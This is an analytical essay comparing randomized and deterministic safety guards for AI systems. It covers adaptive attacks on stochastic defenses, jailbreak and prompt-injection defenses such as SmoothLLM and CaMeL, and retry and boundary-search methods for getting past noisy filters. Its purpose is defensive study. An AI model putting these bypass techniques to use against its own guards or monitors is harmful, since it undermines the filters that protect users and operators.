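Athalye and colleagues showed how to attack randomized defenses by averaging over many random draws, but Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), found that attackers often didn't need to do this. They took five defenses that other researchers had broken with EOT and attacked them with one draw per step, adjusting the number and size of the steps. Between 96 and 100 per cent of the attacks succeeded. Breaking the defense that resized pictures took 200 gradient computations, compared with 30,000 for the EOT attack. The defenses had so little randomness that the noise averaged out over the many steps of an attack.

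More randomness hinders such attacks but also makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs. To compensate, developers usually train the classifier on randomly transformed data. Gao and colleagues argue that this training undoes the benefit of the randomness, because a classifier trained to give the same answer whatever the transformation behaves as if there were no transformation.

They illustrate this with a classifier that sorts numbers into two classes by sign. The numbers in each class are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, around −1 for one class and +1 for the other. Before classification, the defense adds a random number with mean 1, which shifts the inputs to the right on average. The table applies their formulas to an attacker who can shift any number by 0.5 and a defense whose random number has standard deviation 1.

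| Version | Correct without attack | Share of those still correct under attack | Correct under attack overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84% | 82% | 69% |
| Random shift | 71% | 86% | 61% |
| Random shift, classifier retrained | 76% | 84% | 64% |
| Retrained, with a vote among many draws | 84% | 82% | 69% |

Researchers often report robustness as in the third column, counting only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. By that measure the random shift helps, though less as retraining and voting restore accuracy. In the last column, which counts all inputs, the random shift never helps. The defense looks more robust in the third column only because it misclassifies many of the vulnerable inputs even without an attack, which excludes them from the count.

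This example is deliberately simple, but Gao and colleagues saw the same trade-off in real classifiers. When they trained a model on pictures transformed by a reduced version of BaRT, its accuracy on ordinary pictures rose above 90 per cent, but the attack's success rate also rose, to nearly 100 per cent. Smoothing also lost some of its resistance to attacks after such training, although its certificates don't depend on how hard an attack is to find.

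Gao and colleagues suggest still using randomness, but to choose between methods that fail independently, such as recognising a spoken word from different ranges of sound frequencies. An attacker would then have to defeat all the methods, while each one could remain accurate on ordinary inputs.

### What a fixed guard lets testers do

A fixed guard always gives the same input the same verdict, so testers can search a region systematically and trust what they find. Lucas and colleagues rely on this in a method they call a subspace grid-sweep. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, too many to try every combination of small changes. The method instead varies the picture along one to six directions and tests an evenly spaced grid of points. It tests 1,001 points in one direction and up to 531,441 in six directions, with nine points along each.

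The tester then runs a gradient attack restricted to the same directions. If the grid finds mislabelled points that the attack misses, the gradients are probably misleading, and the attack's low success rate is weak evidence that the defense works. Lucas and colleagues tried this on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defense that other researchers had already broken. The table shows the share of vulnerable pictures each method found, out of all those found by any method.

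| Classifier | Grid | Gradient attack, 1 run | Gradient attack, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 95% | 63% | 91% |

The grid worked about equally well in both cases, while a single gradient attack did much worse against the defense. The vulnerable points were still there but were harder to find by following gradients. The example also shows that deterministic defenses can obfuscate gradients, so a fixed seed doesn't guarantee an accurate test, though it makes the problem easier to detect.

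The method tests only a small fraction of the possible changes, so a clean result doesn't show that a guard is safe. A tester could do something similar with text, for instance by trying every combination of four alternatives for each of ten words in a request, which gives about a million versions. With a random guard, the tester would have to try each version many times to learn how often it passed.

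### Language model defenses under adaptive attack

The same difficulty has appeared with language models. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested several defenses against a strong attacker with full access to the model and the defense. The attacker could add a short string to each of 50 harmful requests. The systems refused 0 to 2 per cent of the attacked requests with four deterministic defenses on three models, and 62 to 88 per cent with three random defenses, including SmoothLLM.

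Chen and colleagues do not believe the random defenses are as strong as these results suggest. The attacker's string was 20 tokens long, enough to change what the whole request appears to mean, and they expect that strings which defeat the defenses exist but that their attack couldn't find them. They have not demonstrated this by producing such strings, but it is consistent with SmoothLLM's poor results against fluent rewritten requests. They could also prove much less robustness than the attack results suggest. For one smoothed safety classifier, the certificate covered an average of about six changed tokens in the added string.

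The tests by Nasr and colleagues show how wrong an evaluation can be even without randomness. The twelve defenses they broke include special instructions to the model, training on known attacks, and separate filters, and few if any depend on fresh random draws. Two defenses that mark or repeat parts of the prompt let through as few as 1 per cent of a fixed set of attacks, but more than 95 per cent of attacks that adapted to them. Of four filters, three failed against more than 90 per cent of adaptive attacks and the fourth against 71 per cent. Attackers in the filter tests could see the filter's score as well as its verdict, which is more than most real attackers see.

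People did even better than programs. In an online contest, more than 500 participants collectively succeeded at all of the selected tasks, while an automated search succeeded at 69 per cent of them. The participants often had only limited feedback from the system.

Two of the twelve defenses relied on a secret, so they are the closest to randomized defenses. One of them compares the model's behaviour on the real task and on a hidden dummy task. An automated attack defeated it 76 per cent of the time when the attacker didn't know the design, and 95 per cent of the time when the attacker did. The attacker didn't need to guess the secret if an attack could work around it.

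Most of the defenses that failed were deterministic, so these results don't show that deterministic defenses are safer. But adding randomness would make it harder for testers to discover how inaccurate a defense's published figures are.

### How far the argument reaches

Most of the evidence against randomness comes from tests on image classifiers in which the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. Attackers on a commercial chatbot normally have neither weights nor gradients. Lucas and colleagues limit their advice to defenses meant to withstand attackers with full access, because randomness does hamper black-box attacks. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), a summary for a wider audience, Gao and colleagues likewise say that noise hinders an attacker who can make only a few queries. They add in the full paper that an attacker may be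 able to work out the transformation from the system's answers and do the averaging privately, unless the operator keeps changing the transformation.

The retry argument, by contrast, applies to any guard whose mistakes vary from one try to the next, and the attacker needs to see only the verdict. It is weaker when failed tries carry a heavy penalty or when attackers reword the request each time, since rewording gives them new chances against a deterministic guard too.

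Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a random defense also test a fixed-seed copy, which partly solves the testing problem without giving up randomness. Testing the copy measures how well the defense holds if attackers learn the random draws, while a strong EOT attack on the random version measures how well it holds if they don't. Under the best attacks so far, those figures for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 are about 17 and 46 per cent, both well below the 71 per cent that its developers first reported.

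## The case for determinism: decisions that can be replayed and audited

People who run, investigate or regulate a guard often need to know how it reached a particular verdict, and the natural first step is to rerun it on the same input. This works if the guard is fixed and the operator has kept the input. With a randomized guard, the second verdict may differ from the first even if nothing has gone wrong.

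### Who needs to reproduce a verdict

Engineers need reproducible verdicts to test a change to a guard. They run the old and new versions on the same saved requests and compare the verdicts. Suppose the change affects 20 of 10,000 requests. If the guard is deterministic, exactly those 20 verdicts differ. If chance also changes the verdict on 1 per cent of requests between any two runs, about 120 differ, and the engineers must rerun each of those requests many times to find the 20 that the change affected.

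When a log records that a guard allowed an agent's payment to a fraudster, an investigator can replay the saved input. If a deterministic guard allows the payment again, the guard itself made the mistake. If it blocks the payment, something else must have differed the first time, such as the guard's version or the text that reached it. Replaying the input through a randomized guard that allows such payments one time in ten doesn't help tell these explanations apart, because the guard will probably block the payment whichever is true.

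A user appealing a refusal may want to know whether the guard treats other people the same way, and a regulator may want to know whether the guard in use is the one the company tested. Both can check a deterministic guard by running a few inputs whose verdicts they already know, and one mismatch proves a difference. If the guard is randomized, they have to compare how often it gives each verdict, which takes far more tests.

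### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to keep records, but it does not require them to be deterministic. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace dangerous situations and monitor the system in use. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in those respects. It also covers protection against inputs designed to make a model err.

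Neither article requires a system to give the same output for the same input. Article 15 requires a consistent level of performance, so a randomized guard with a stable error rate could apparently comply. An operator could apparently also satisfy Article 12 with a log that records verdicts but not the random draws behind them, and nobody could then replay those verdicts.

These duties do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the part of the Act that contains them. This amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or credit decisions, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk systems built into products, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the date as 2 August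 2028 and explains that the delay gives companies time to obtain the technical standards they need. The duties would cover a guard inside a hiring system, as part of that system, but normally not a guard on a general-purpose chatbot.

### Guards that vary by accident

Many guards are language models, and operators who want a fixed verdict usually set the temperature to zero. This is often not enough. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes asking a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

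The cause is how computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then loses the second 4 the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones.

A language model's response to a request can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The server processes requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which its programs add numbers, which can change the result. This is because the fastest way to divide a long sum among the cores of a graphics processor is different for one request than for a hundred. Thinking Machines Lab found that the programs used to generate text add numbers in a set order for a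 given batch size, so the variation does not come from cores finishing in an unpredictable order, as is commonly thought. The server is deterministic if its input includes everyone's requests, but no single user can see or control those.

Such small differences matter when two tokens are almost equally likely, because they can change which one the model chooses and, as a result, everything it writes afterwards. A guard that answers with one word should be affected only when that word is nearly tied with another, but a guard that reasons at length first is probably more exposed, because a near-tie at any point can change the rest of its reasoning.

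Larsen measured both effects in a study of refusals. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 gave five identical replies to 73.4 per cent of harmful requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so for 17.6 per cent. Most of the differences were in wording, since the judged outcome changed for only 5.1 per cent of requests on Llama and 9.2 per cent on Qwen.

Some of those changes came from the judge, a Claude model that worked much like an output filter. When all five replies to a request were identical, the judge still gave them mixed labels for 1 of 643 requests on Llama and 9 of 154 on Qwen. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature of 1, so deliberate sampling probably explains part of this. An operator who builds a guard from a hosted model and keeps the default settings could get the same result.

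Accidental variation has the disadvantages of deliberate randomness but little of the benefit. It makes replay unreliable and lets some attacks succeed on retry. Yet it changes verdicts only very close to the decision boundary, so it does little to hide the boundary from an attacker searching for it. The operator also doesn't know how the variation is distributed and can't record it as they would a random seed.

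### What it costs to remove the variation

The server can avoid this problem by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which engineers call batch invariance. With this change, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's answers were identical. However, the server runs more slowly because it can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

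LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller slowdown from building the same method into SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. The slowdown averaged 34 per cent on the two faster configurations. In one test, the server produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials in its normal mode and only one in deterministic mode. LMSYS still recommended the mode mainly for debugging and for experiments that others need to reproduce.

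Serving is also harder when only some requests need determinism. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single such request forces its whole batch to use the slower programs, which cuts the server's output by 56 per cent. LLM-42 avoids this by generating text at normal speed and then checking only the requests that need determinism, redoing any part that fails. This works well when such requests are rare, but *CoRun* (2026) found that when every request needs determinism, the constant checking makes LLM-42 slower than ordinary batch invariance. CoRun does better in that case by padding every batch to a fixed shape. *Detent* (2026) presents a batch-invariant system that runs at close to normal speed.

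Making a guard deterministic should require only modest extra computing power, even with the older methods. The guard checks every request, so it must always run deterministically, but the chatbot behind it can keep varying its responses. If a guard uses 5 per cent of a system's computing power and determinism makes it take 34 per cent longer, the whole system needs about 1.7 per cent more computing power.

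Thinking Machines Lab notes that even with batch invariance, results can change with the type of graphics processor and the software version. An investigator who wants to replay a two-year-old verdict therefore needs the original input, model and software, and the same type of processor.

### Rules that need no secrecy

A classifier's decisions can be reproducible and still wrong. The strongest modern argument for determinism therefore concerns a different kind of guard, one that enforces hard-coded rules about what an agent may do with untrusted data. Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a detector that catches 99 per cent of attacks fails as a security measure, because attackers will look for the other 1 per cent.

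Willison had earlier proposed dividing an agent between a privileged language model, which plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined one, which reads that text but has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) adds rules about where data may go. Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about a meeting. The privileged model sees only this request and writes a short program that gets the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the reminder to that address.

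A separate program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and labels every value with its source and who may read it. The address came from an email, so the interpreter labels it untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a rule, which is an ordinary Python function. The function checks the tool, the values and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. Here, the rule might allow reading any email but sending only to a trusted address.

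Suppose the email contains hidden instructions to send the user's files to a stranger. The quarantined model may follow them, but it can only return a wrong address. It cannot add a step to the plan, and the rule blocks the message to the untrusted address or asks the user to approve it. An attacker gains little from reading the rules, and the rule gives the same result every time the attack is repeated. The language models inside CaMeL may still produce different plans from one run to the next, but the same rules apply to every plan.

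### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks with planted injections in areas such as banking, travel and workplace chat. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. This drop is small, but later tests have found much larger ones.

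Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With its rules on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs on each of two models, compared with 32 and 34 with the rules off. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, tested four newer models on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. CaMeL completed 4 to 6 tasks with its rules on and 13 to 17 with them off. Their own system, ELBA, lets agents alternate between reading data and using tools instead of planning everything in advance. It completed 8 to 10 tasks with rules on.

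The choice of rules strongly affects how many tasks an agent can complete. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two policies with the same enforcement program, called FORGE. A strict policy from an earlier system, FIDES, reduced the share of successful attacks from 14.1 to 0.6 per cent, and a policy that tracks where data came from reduced it to 0.9 per cent. The second policy let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks as the first.

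| System and tasks | Completed without the rules | Completed with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, original AgentDojo result | 84% | 77% |
| CaMeL, banking | 67–71% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL, Slack | 62–81% | 19–29% |
| ELBA, Slack | 67–86% | 38–48% |
| FORGE, strict policy | 83.7% | 33.2% |
| FORGE, data-origin policy | 83.7% | 62.5% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since they involve different models and tasks. The 84 per cent is for an agent without CaMeL, while the two reruns used CaMeL with only its rules removed, keeping its division between two models. But the losses occur mainly because some tasks require the agent to act on untrusted data, such as paying a bill whose details are in a file. A rule that forbids this blocks legitimate bills as well as forged ones.

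### What the rules buy

The benefit of CaMeL's rules is hard to see on AgentDojo because current models already resist most of its planted attacks. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL and found that 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded with the rules off, and none of 588 with them on. They estimate that splitting the work between two models defeats about two-thirds of the task-attack combinations even without the rules, because the plan for the user's task never includes the action the attacker wants.

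Zhou and colleagues found that no attack succeeded against CaMeL or ELBA in their main test, even with the rules off. They therefore simulated the worst case by changing ELBA so that the model reading a planted instruction always received it as its own task. Without rules, 15 to 42 per cent of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. All 2,940 failed when the rules were on, but the share of tasks completed fell from 67–76 per cent to 40–48 per cent.

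This test shows the rules' advantage over a trained classifier most clearly. A cleverer attack can lower a classifier's detection rate, but the rules held even when the attacker had complete control of what the model tried to do. Zhou and colleagues point out that such a guard blocks everything its policy forbids, however many harmless actions it also blocks. It can also save people work, because actions the rules allow need no human approval. Willison worries that people who see too many of the remaining approval requests will start to approve everything.

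The guarantee covers only what the policy forbids. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), TACIT, which checks an agent's code against similar rules before running it, blocked every AgentDojo injection but one. In that case, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews in which the attacker had recommended another, and the policy allowed it to show reviews to the user.

Policies can also permit too little. To recover some of the lost tasks, Garby and colleagues built an agent whose plan can "endorse" certain untrusted data, which means approving it for use before any model has read it. With one model, this raised the number of completed banking runs from 30 to 36 out of 48. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Both were on a task in which the user told the agent to pay whatever a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Rules based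 on the origin of data cannot distinguish the original file from the altered one, because both come from the same place.

CaMeL's rules also apply to one action at a time. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket closed or passed on before the agent finishes. No single action breaks this rule, so a check before each action cannot enforce it. The paper's extension to CaMeL checks every path through the plan before it runs. If a path would break a rule, the checker returns it as a counterexample, which the privileged model can use to repair the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

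### Rules can have holes too

Hard-coded rules can fail when the code that enforces them has a bug. Zhou and colleagues describe a fault in March 2026 in which Claude Code's permission rules checked only the first part of a compound command, so a forbidden action later in the command could go ahead.

Garby and colleagues found subtler gaps in CaMeL. The system marks a variable as secret when the plan changes it under a condition that depends on secret data. If the condition is false, the plan skips the change and the variable stays unmarked, even though its unchanged value reveals the secret. They also found that CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted when a plan inserted it into a longer piece of text.

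An attacker can exploit a gap like this every time, but the same consistency helps defenders, who can find the gap by reading the code, confirm it with one test and check that a repair has closed it. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that untrusted data cannot influence trusted results unless the program explicitly endorses that data. The proof doesn't cover what an observer might learn from whether the program finishes, but nobody could prove anything comparable about a classifier trained on examples.

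### Recording and committing to the draw

Supporters of randomness can reply that randomized defenses can also be audited. An operator who logs the input *x* and the random draw *r* can replay any verdict *f*(*x*, *r*) exactly. If the program generates its draws from a seed, the operator can log the seed and each request's position in the sequence instead of each draw.

A decision can be replayed even when the guard is a language model that samples its words. LMSYS explains that SGLang can compute the random choices from a seed supplied with the request, so the same input and seed give the same text at any temperature. The server also has to be batch-invariant, because a recorded seed does not remove the variation caused by how requests are batched.

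A log kept by the operator doesn't prove that the draw was fair. Suppose the guard would block a customer's request one time in ten, and an employee wants that customer blocked. The employee can try about ten seeds, find one that blocks the request and enter it in the log, and the replay will match.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposed cryptographic commitments to prevent this. Before deploying the guard, the operator chooses a secret key *k* and publishes *c* = *H*(*k*), where *H* is a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The guard computes all its draws from *k*. An auditor who later receives *k* checks that *H*(*k*) equals *c*, then recomputes the draws and verdicts. The operator cannot substitute another key, because finding one with the same hash is also practically impossible.

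A dishonest operator could still try many keys before publishing *c* and keep the most convenient one. To prevent this, the operator can combine *k* with a public random number that nobody knew when *c* appeared, such as a later lottery result. Kroll and colleagues also discuss zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator prove that a verdict followed from the committed rule and key without revealing either.

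Keeping a key private matters even after the operator has replaced it. Suppose the filter from the earlier examples, whose threshold lies between 0.4 and 0.6, blocked a request one week and allowed the same text the next. An attacker who knows only the verdicts learns that the request's score is somewhere in that range. If the operator then publishes the old keys, the attacker can work out that the thresholds were 0.546 and 0.588 and that the score lies between them. Publishing old keys lets the attacker remove the noise from past verdicts and map the filter's boundary, so it is safer to give the keys only to an auditor.

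### Keyed randomness step by step

A keyed guard computes each draw *r* from a secret key *k* and the request text *x*, as *r* = *F*(*k*, *x*), where *F* is a keyed hash function. The operator can recompute any draw from the key and the saved text, and so doesn't have to log it.

Suppose *F* produces a number *u* between 0 and 1, and the filter sets its threshold at 0.4 + 0.2*u*. For a harmful request that scores 0.58, the hash gives *u* = 0.73. The threshold is then 0.546, so the filter blocks the request every time the attacker repeats it. If the attacker adds a comma, the score barely changes, but the hash gives an unrelated number, say 0.94, which raises the threshold to 0.588 and lets the request through.

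Honest users also get the same verdict when they resend the same text. A harmless question that scores 0.42 has a one in ten chance of being blocked by an unlucky draw. If this happens, a guard with fresh randomness would probably allow it on the second try, but the keyed guard blocks that wording until the operator changes the key. However, everyone who sends exactly the same text gets the same verdict, which makes an appeal easier to judge.

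An attacker can also use small changes to average out the noise. Suppose the attacker sends 100 versions of the request that differ only in punctuation and all score 0.58. About 10 will pass, with a standard error of 3. The attacker can work out the score from the pass rate, since a rate *p* corresponds to a score of 0.6 − 0.2*p*. With 100 versions, the estimate is accurate to within about 0.006.

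The operator can make this harder by removing capitals, spaces and punctuation before computing the hash, so that requests differing only in those get the same draw. Rewording the request still produces a new draw. Hashing a cruder summary of the text would give the same draw to more rewordings, but also to unrelated requests.

Diffix, a system for answering statistical questions about personal data, is an example of how serious this weakness can be. It added "sticky" noise to its answers, which stayed the same when a question was repeated, so nobody could remove it by asking again. Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues got around this in *When the Signal Is in the Noise* (2019) by adding conditions to a question that left the true answer unchanged but produced new noise. Part of the noise also depended on which people matched the question, so it carried information about them. By comparing the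 answers to matched pairs of questions, they could usually infer a private fact about a particular person.

A guard can avoid the second flaw by making its draws depend only on the key and the text. The first is harder to avoid, because the same request can be worded in so many ways. Keyed randomness also depends on keeping the key secret. An attacker who steals it can privately compute the draws for many variants and send only one with a high threshold, so a request that would have needed about ten tries may pass on the first.

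### Replay is not explanation

A verdict can be reproducible without having an explanation that a person could understand. A trained classifier with fixed weights blocks the same request every time, but its billions of weights are not a reason for blocking it. Conversely, a shop that randomly sends one purchase in twenty to a human reviewer can explain each review as a random selection, even if it kept no record of the draw and cannot replay it.

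| | Verdict can be replayed | Verdict cannot be replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Reason is clear | CaMeL's rule against sending to an untrusted address | Random spot check with no record of the draw |
| Reason is unclear | Trained classifier with fixed weights on a batch-invariant server | The same classifier with unrecorded noise |

Recording a randomized guard's seeds and keys makes its decisions replayable, but it doesn't make the reasons for them any clearer. An operator could tell a user that a request scored 0.42 against a threshold of 0.41, and an auditor could confirm both numbers. The user still wouldn't know what was wrong with the request, or why a nearly identical one passed.

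Replay makes it easier to look for an explanation of a verdict. An investigator can delete one sentence from a blocked request, run the guard again and see whether the verdict changes. With a keyed guard, the deletion also changes the random draw, so a new verdict might be due to the new draw rather than the missing sentence. The investigator has to keep the original draw *r* and compare *f*(*x*, *r*) with *f*(*x*′, *r*), where *x*′ is the shortened text. This is possible only if the operator built the guard so that an auditor can supply the draw separately from the request.

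## Does noise cost attackers more than repeated tries give them?

A randomized guard makes each answer less informative to an attacker, but a blocked request may pass if the attacker sends it again. Both effects depend on how often noise changes the guard's verdict, so we can compare them in a single model.

### One model for both effects

Suppose every input has a true verdict, and the guard reverses it with probability *q* on each try, independently of earlier tries. An attack such as HopSkipJump sends many slightly altered inputs and adds up the answers to estimate a direction. The reversals shrink the useful part of that sum to a fraction 1 − 2*q* of its noiseless size, but leave the random scatter about as large as before. More queries reduce the relative scatter only with the square root of their number, so for the same accuracy the attacker needs about

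1/(1 − 2*q*)²

times as many. The number of repeats needed to settle a single verdict by majority grows at about the same rate, according to *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009).

Binary search for a threshold follows a slightly different formula. *An Efficient Noisy Binary Search in Graphs via Median Approximation* (2020) shows that finding one of *n* positions takes roughly log₂ *n* / (1 − *H*(*q*)) queries. *H*(*q*) is the entropy of a reversal, which is 0 if the guard never reverses a verdict and 1 if it does so half the time. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that no search method can do substantially better. At *q* = 0.1, a search that takes 20 queries without noise takes about 38. A cruder method, asking each question seven times and taking the majority answer, takes 140 queries and still gets at least one answer wrong in about 5 per cent of searches.

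A blocked request passes at least once in *N* tries with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ, where *q* is its chance of passing on each try. This is the same rule used in the case for determinism.

| Reversal rate *q* | Queries to estimate a direction | Queries for a binary search | Chance that a blocked request passes within 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.04 times as many | 1.09 times | 18% |
| 0.1 | 1.6 times | 1.9 times | 88% |
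| 0.3 | 6.3 times | 8.4 times | 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 25 times | 34 times | More than 99.9% |

Noise helps the attacker much more than it hinders them. Suppose it takes 10,000 queries to find a way past the fixed guard. Reversing a tenth of the verdicts at random lengthens that search to about 15,600 queries, but the attacker can skip the search and resubmit the original request, which gets through after ten tries on average. Raising *q*, the fraction of verdicts reversed, makes the search much harder but also reduces the number of retries needed.

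*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) rejects constant reversal rates for a different reason. Its attacker wants to copy a classifier rather than get one request past it, and a reversal rate of *q* multiplies the number of answers needed for a good copy by only 1/(1 − 2*q*)². The paper instead recommends noise that depends on the input.

### An attack built for noisy answers

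Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) measured the extra queries that noise requires by redesigning HopSkipJump for classifiers that answer partly at random. Their attack, *PopSkipJump*, replaces the binary search with one that keeps a running estimate of where the boundary lies, how gradually the answers change across it, and how often they are wrong elsewhere. It sends each query to the point expected to give the most information. It then uses the estimated noise to calculate how many queries the next direction estimate needs to be as accurate as HopSkipJump's would be without noise.

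The table shows results for 500 small images of handwritten digits when the classifier gave a random wrong label to some queries. The first number is the median size of the change needed to reach the decision boundary (smaller is better for the attacker), and the second is the median number of queries.

| Wrong labels | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, asking three times | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
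| None | 0.61 (12,844) | 0.59 (38,532) | 0.60 (14,270) |
| 5% | 2.16 (13,333) | 0.75 (42,009) | 0.63 (17,856) |
| 10% | 3.67 (13,108) | 1.32 (40,813) | 0.65 (17,931) |

HopSkipJump fails badly when 5 per cent of answers are wrong, while PopSkipJump does almost as well as before with about 25 per cent more queries. When 10 per cent are wrong, the number of queries grows by less than the factor of 1.6 that the formula predicts, probably in part because of the type of noise. There are ten possible digits, so a random replacement for an already wrong label is rarely the true one, and most errors on the far side of the boundary don't mislead the attacker.

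Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested several published random defenses, including added pixel noise and random cropping. They concluded that these offered almost no extra robustness, because PopSkipJump's images ended up as close to the originals as HopSkipJump's did without a defense. But that comparison sets no limit on queries. PopSkipJump could need a million at high noise levels, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that the feasibility of such attacks will depend greatly on the noise.

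This helps explain why a little noise stopped most decision-based attacks in Byun and colleagues' tests, where the attackers did not adjust for it. Against an attacker who models the noise, a randomized defense mainly increases the number of queries an attack needs, so its value depends on how many the attacker can make.

### Noise only near the boundary

If a filter reverses its verdicts at a constant rate, a blatantly harmful request is as likely to have its verdict reversed as a doubtful one. The filter from the earlier examples, whose threshold varies between 0.4 and 0.6, reverses verdicts only for requests that score within that range. Compared with a fixed threshold of 0.5, it reverses the verdict half the time for a request that scores 0.5, 10 per cent of the time at 0.58, and never at 0.9.

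Noise of this kind lets fewer harmful requests through because retries help only with requests that are already close to passing. If nine in ten harmful requests score above 0.6, those requests never pass, however often the attacker repeats them. The noise is also greatest near the decision boundary, where a boundary search sends its queries. PopSkipJump takes larger steps to compensate, as the attackers in Qin and colleagues' tests did.

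A defense called the boundary differentially private layer reverses labels only within a set distance of the model's decision boundary. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) gives the reversal rate in that region as 0.48 in one experiment, although the formula it quotes gives about 0.465. At those rates, determining the correct label in that region takes roughly 200 to 600 times as many queries as it would without the defense. Still, *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) points out that attackers in the designers' own experiments reached an extraction rate close to 90 per cent when they sent enough queries.

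An attacker can find the edges of the band and take the midpoint without settling any verdict inside it. Repeated queries with an input inside the band soon get two different answers, while an input outside always gets the same one. If the attacker asks eight times at each step, an input inside the band gives eight identical answers less than 1 per cent of the time. A 20-step search for one edge then takes about 160 queries. Noise that fades out gradually, as in the filter with the varying threshold, makes the edges harder to find.

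*Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu, 2026) describes a defense for systems that predict costs from information about a user and return only the best decision, such as which videos to recommend. An ordinary classifier is a special case of such a system. The defense randomizes a decision only near the boundary, where a small change in the predicted costs would alter it, and stores the answer so that a repeated query gets the same one. Much like keyed randomness, this prevents an attacker from averaging out the noise by repeating a query.

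The average loss in decision quality provably grows at most in proportion to the width of the noisy band. The attacker's copy also has a provable minimum error, but only if the attacker treats every answer as the best decision. An attacker who allows for the noise might make a more accurate copy.

### Noise that only adds blocks

A guard can also add noise only toward blocking. It still blocks every input it would block without noise, and it blocks each remaining input with probability *q*. An attacker then can't get a request through by resending it if the guard would block it without noise.

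The extra refusals mostly affect ordinary users, because they send most of the requests that would otherwise pass. At *q* = 0.1, the guard refuses one harmless request in ten, about 200 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's newer classifiers flag.

One-sided noise also does little to hide the true verdict. A single "allow" proves that the true verdict is "allow". When it is and *q* is 0.1, the chance of two blocks in a row is 1 per cent, and of three in a row 0.1 per cent. With noise in both directions, the attacker has to take the majority of five answers to reduce the error to about 1 per cent.

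*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) relates the length of a search under lopsided noise to the capacity of a communication channel, the most information each answer can carry. By that measure, one-sided noise makes a binary search about 1.3 times as long at *q* = 0.1 and twice as long at *q* = 0.3. Two-sided noise makes it about 1.9 times as long at *q* = 0.1 and 8.4 times as long at *q* = 0.3.

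Whether noise lets through requests that a fixed guard would block also depends on the fixed guard's threshold. The filter whose threshold varies between 0.4 and 0.6 sometimes allows requests that a fixed threshold of 0.5 would block, but compared with a fixed threshold of 0.6, it only adds blocks. A fixed threshold of 0.4 blocks everything the random filter ever blocks, and an attacker gains nothing by repeating a request, but it refuses more harmless requests. A fair test therefore compares guards that refuse about the same share of harmless requests.

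### Misleading an attacker without fresh randomness

A defense can mislead an attacker with a fixed rule instead of random answers. One example is the Dashed Line Defense, which Fu and colleagues designed against score-based attacks. These attacks try to reduce the correct label's lead over the runner-up step by step. The defense changes that lead but leaves the label unchanged.

The rule divides the possible values of the lead into intervals of length *τ*. If the true lead is *u* above the bottom *b* of its interval, the system shows one of two values:

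upper branch: *b* + *hτ* + (1 − *h*)*u*

lower branch: *b* + *hτ* − *hu*

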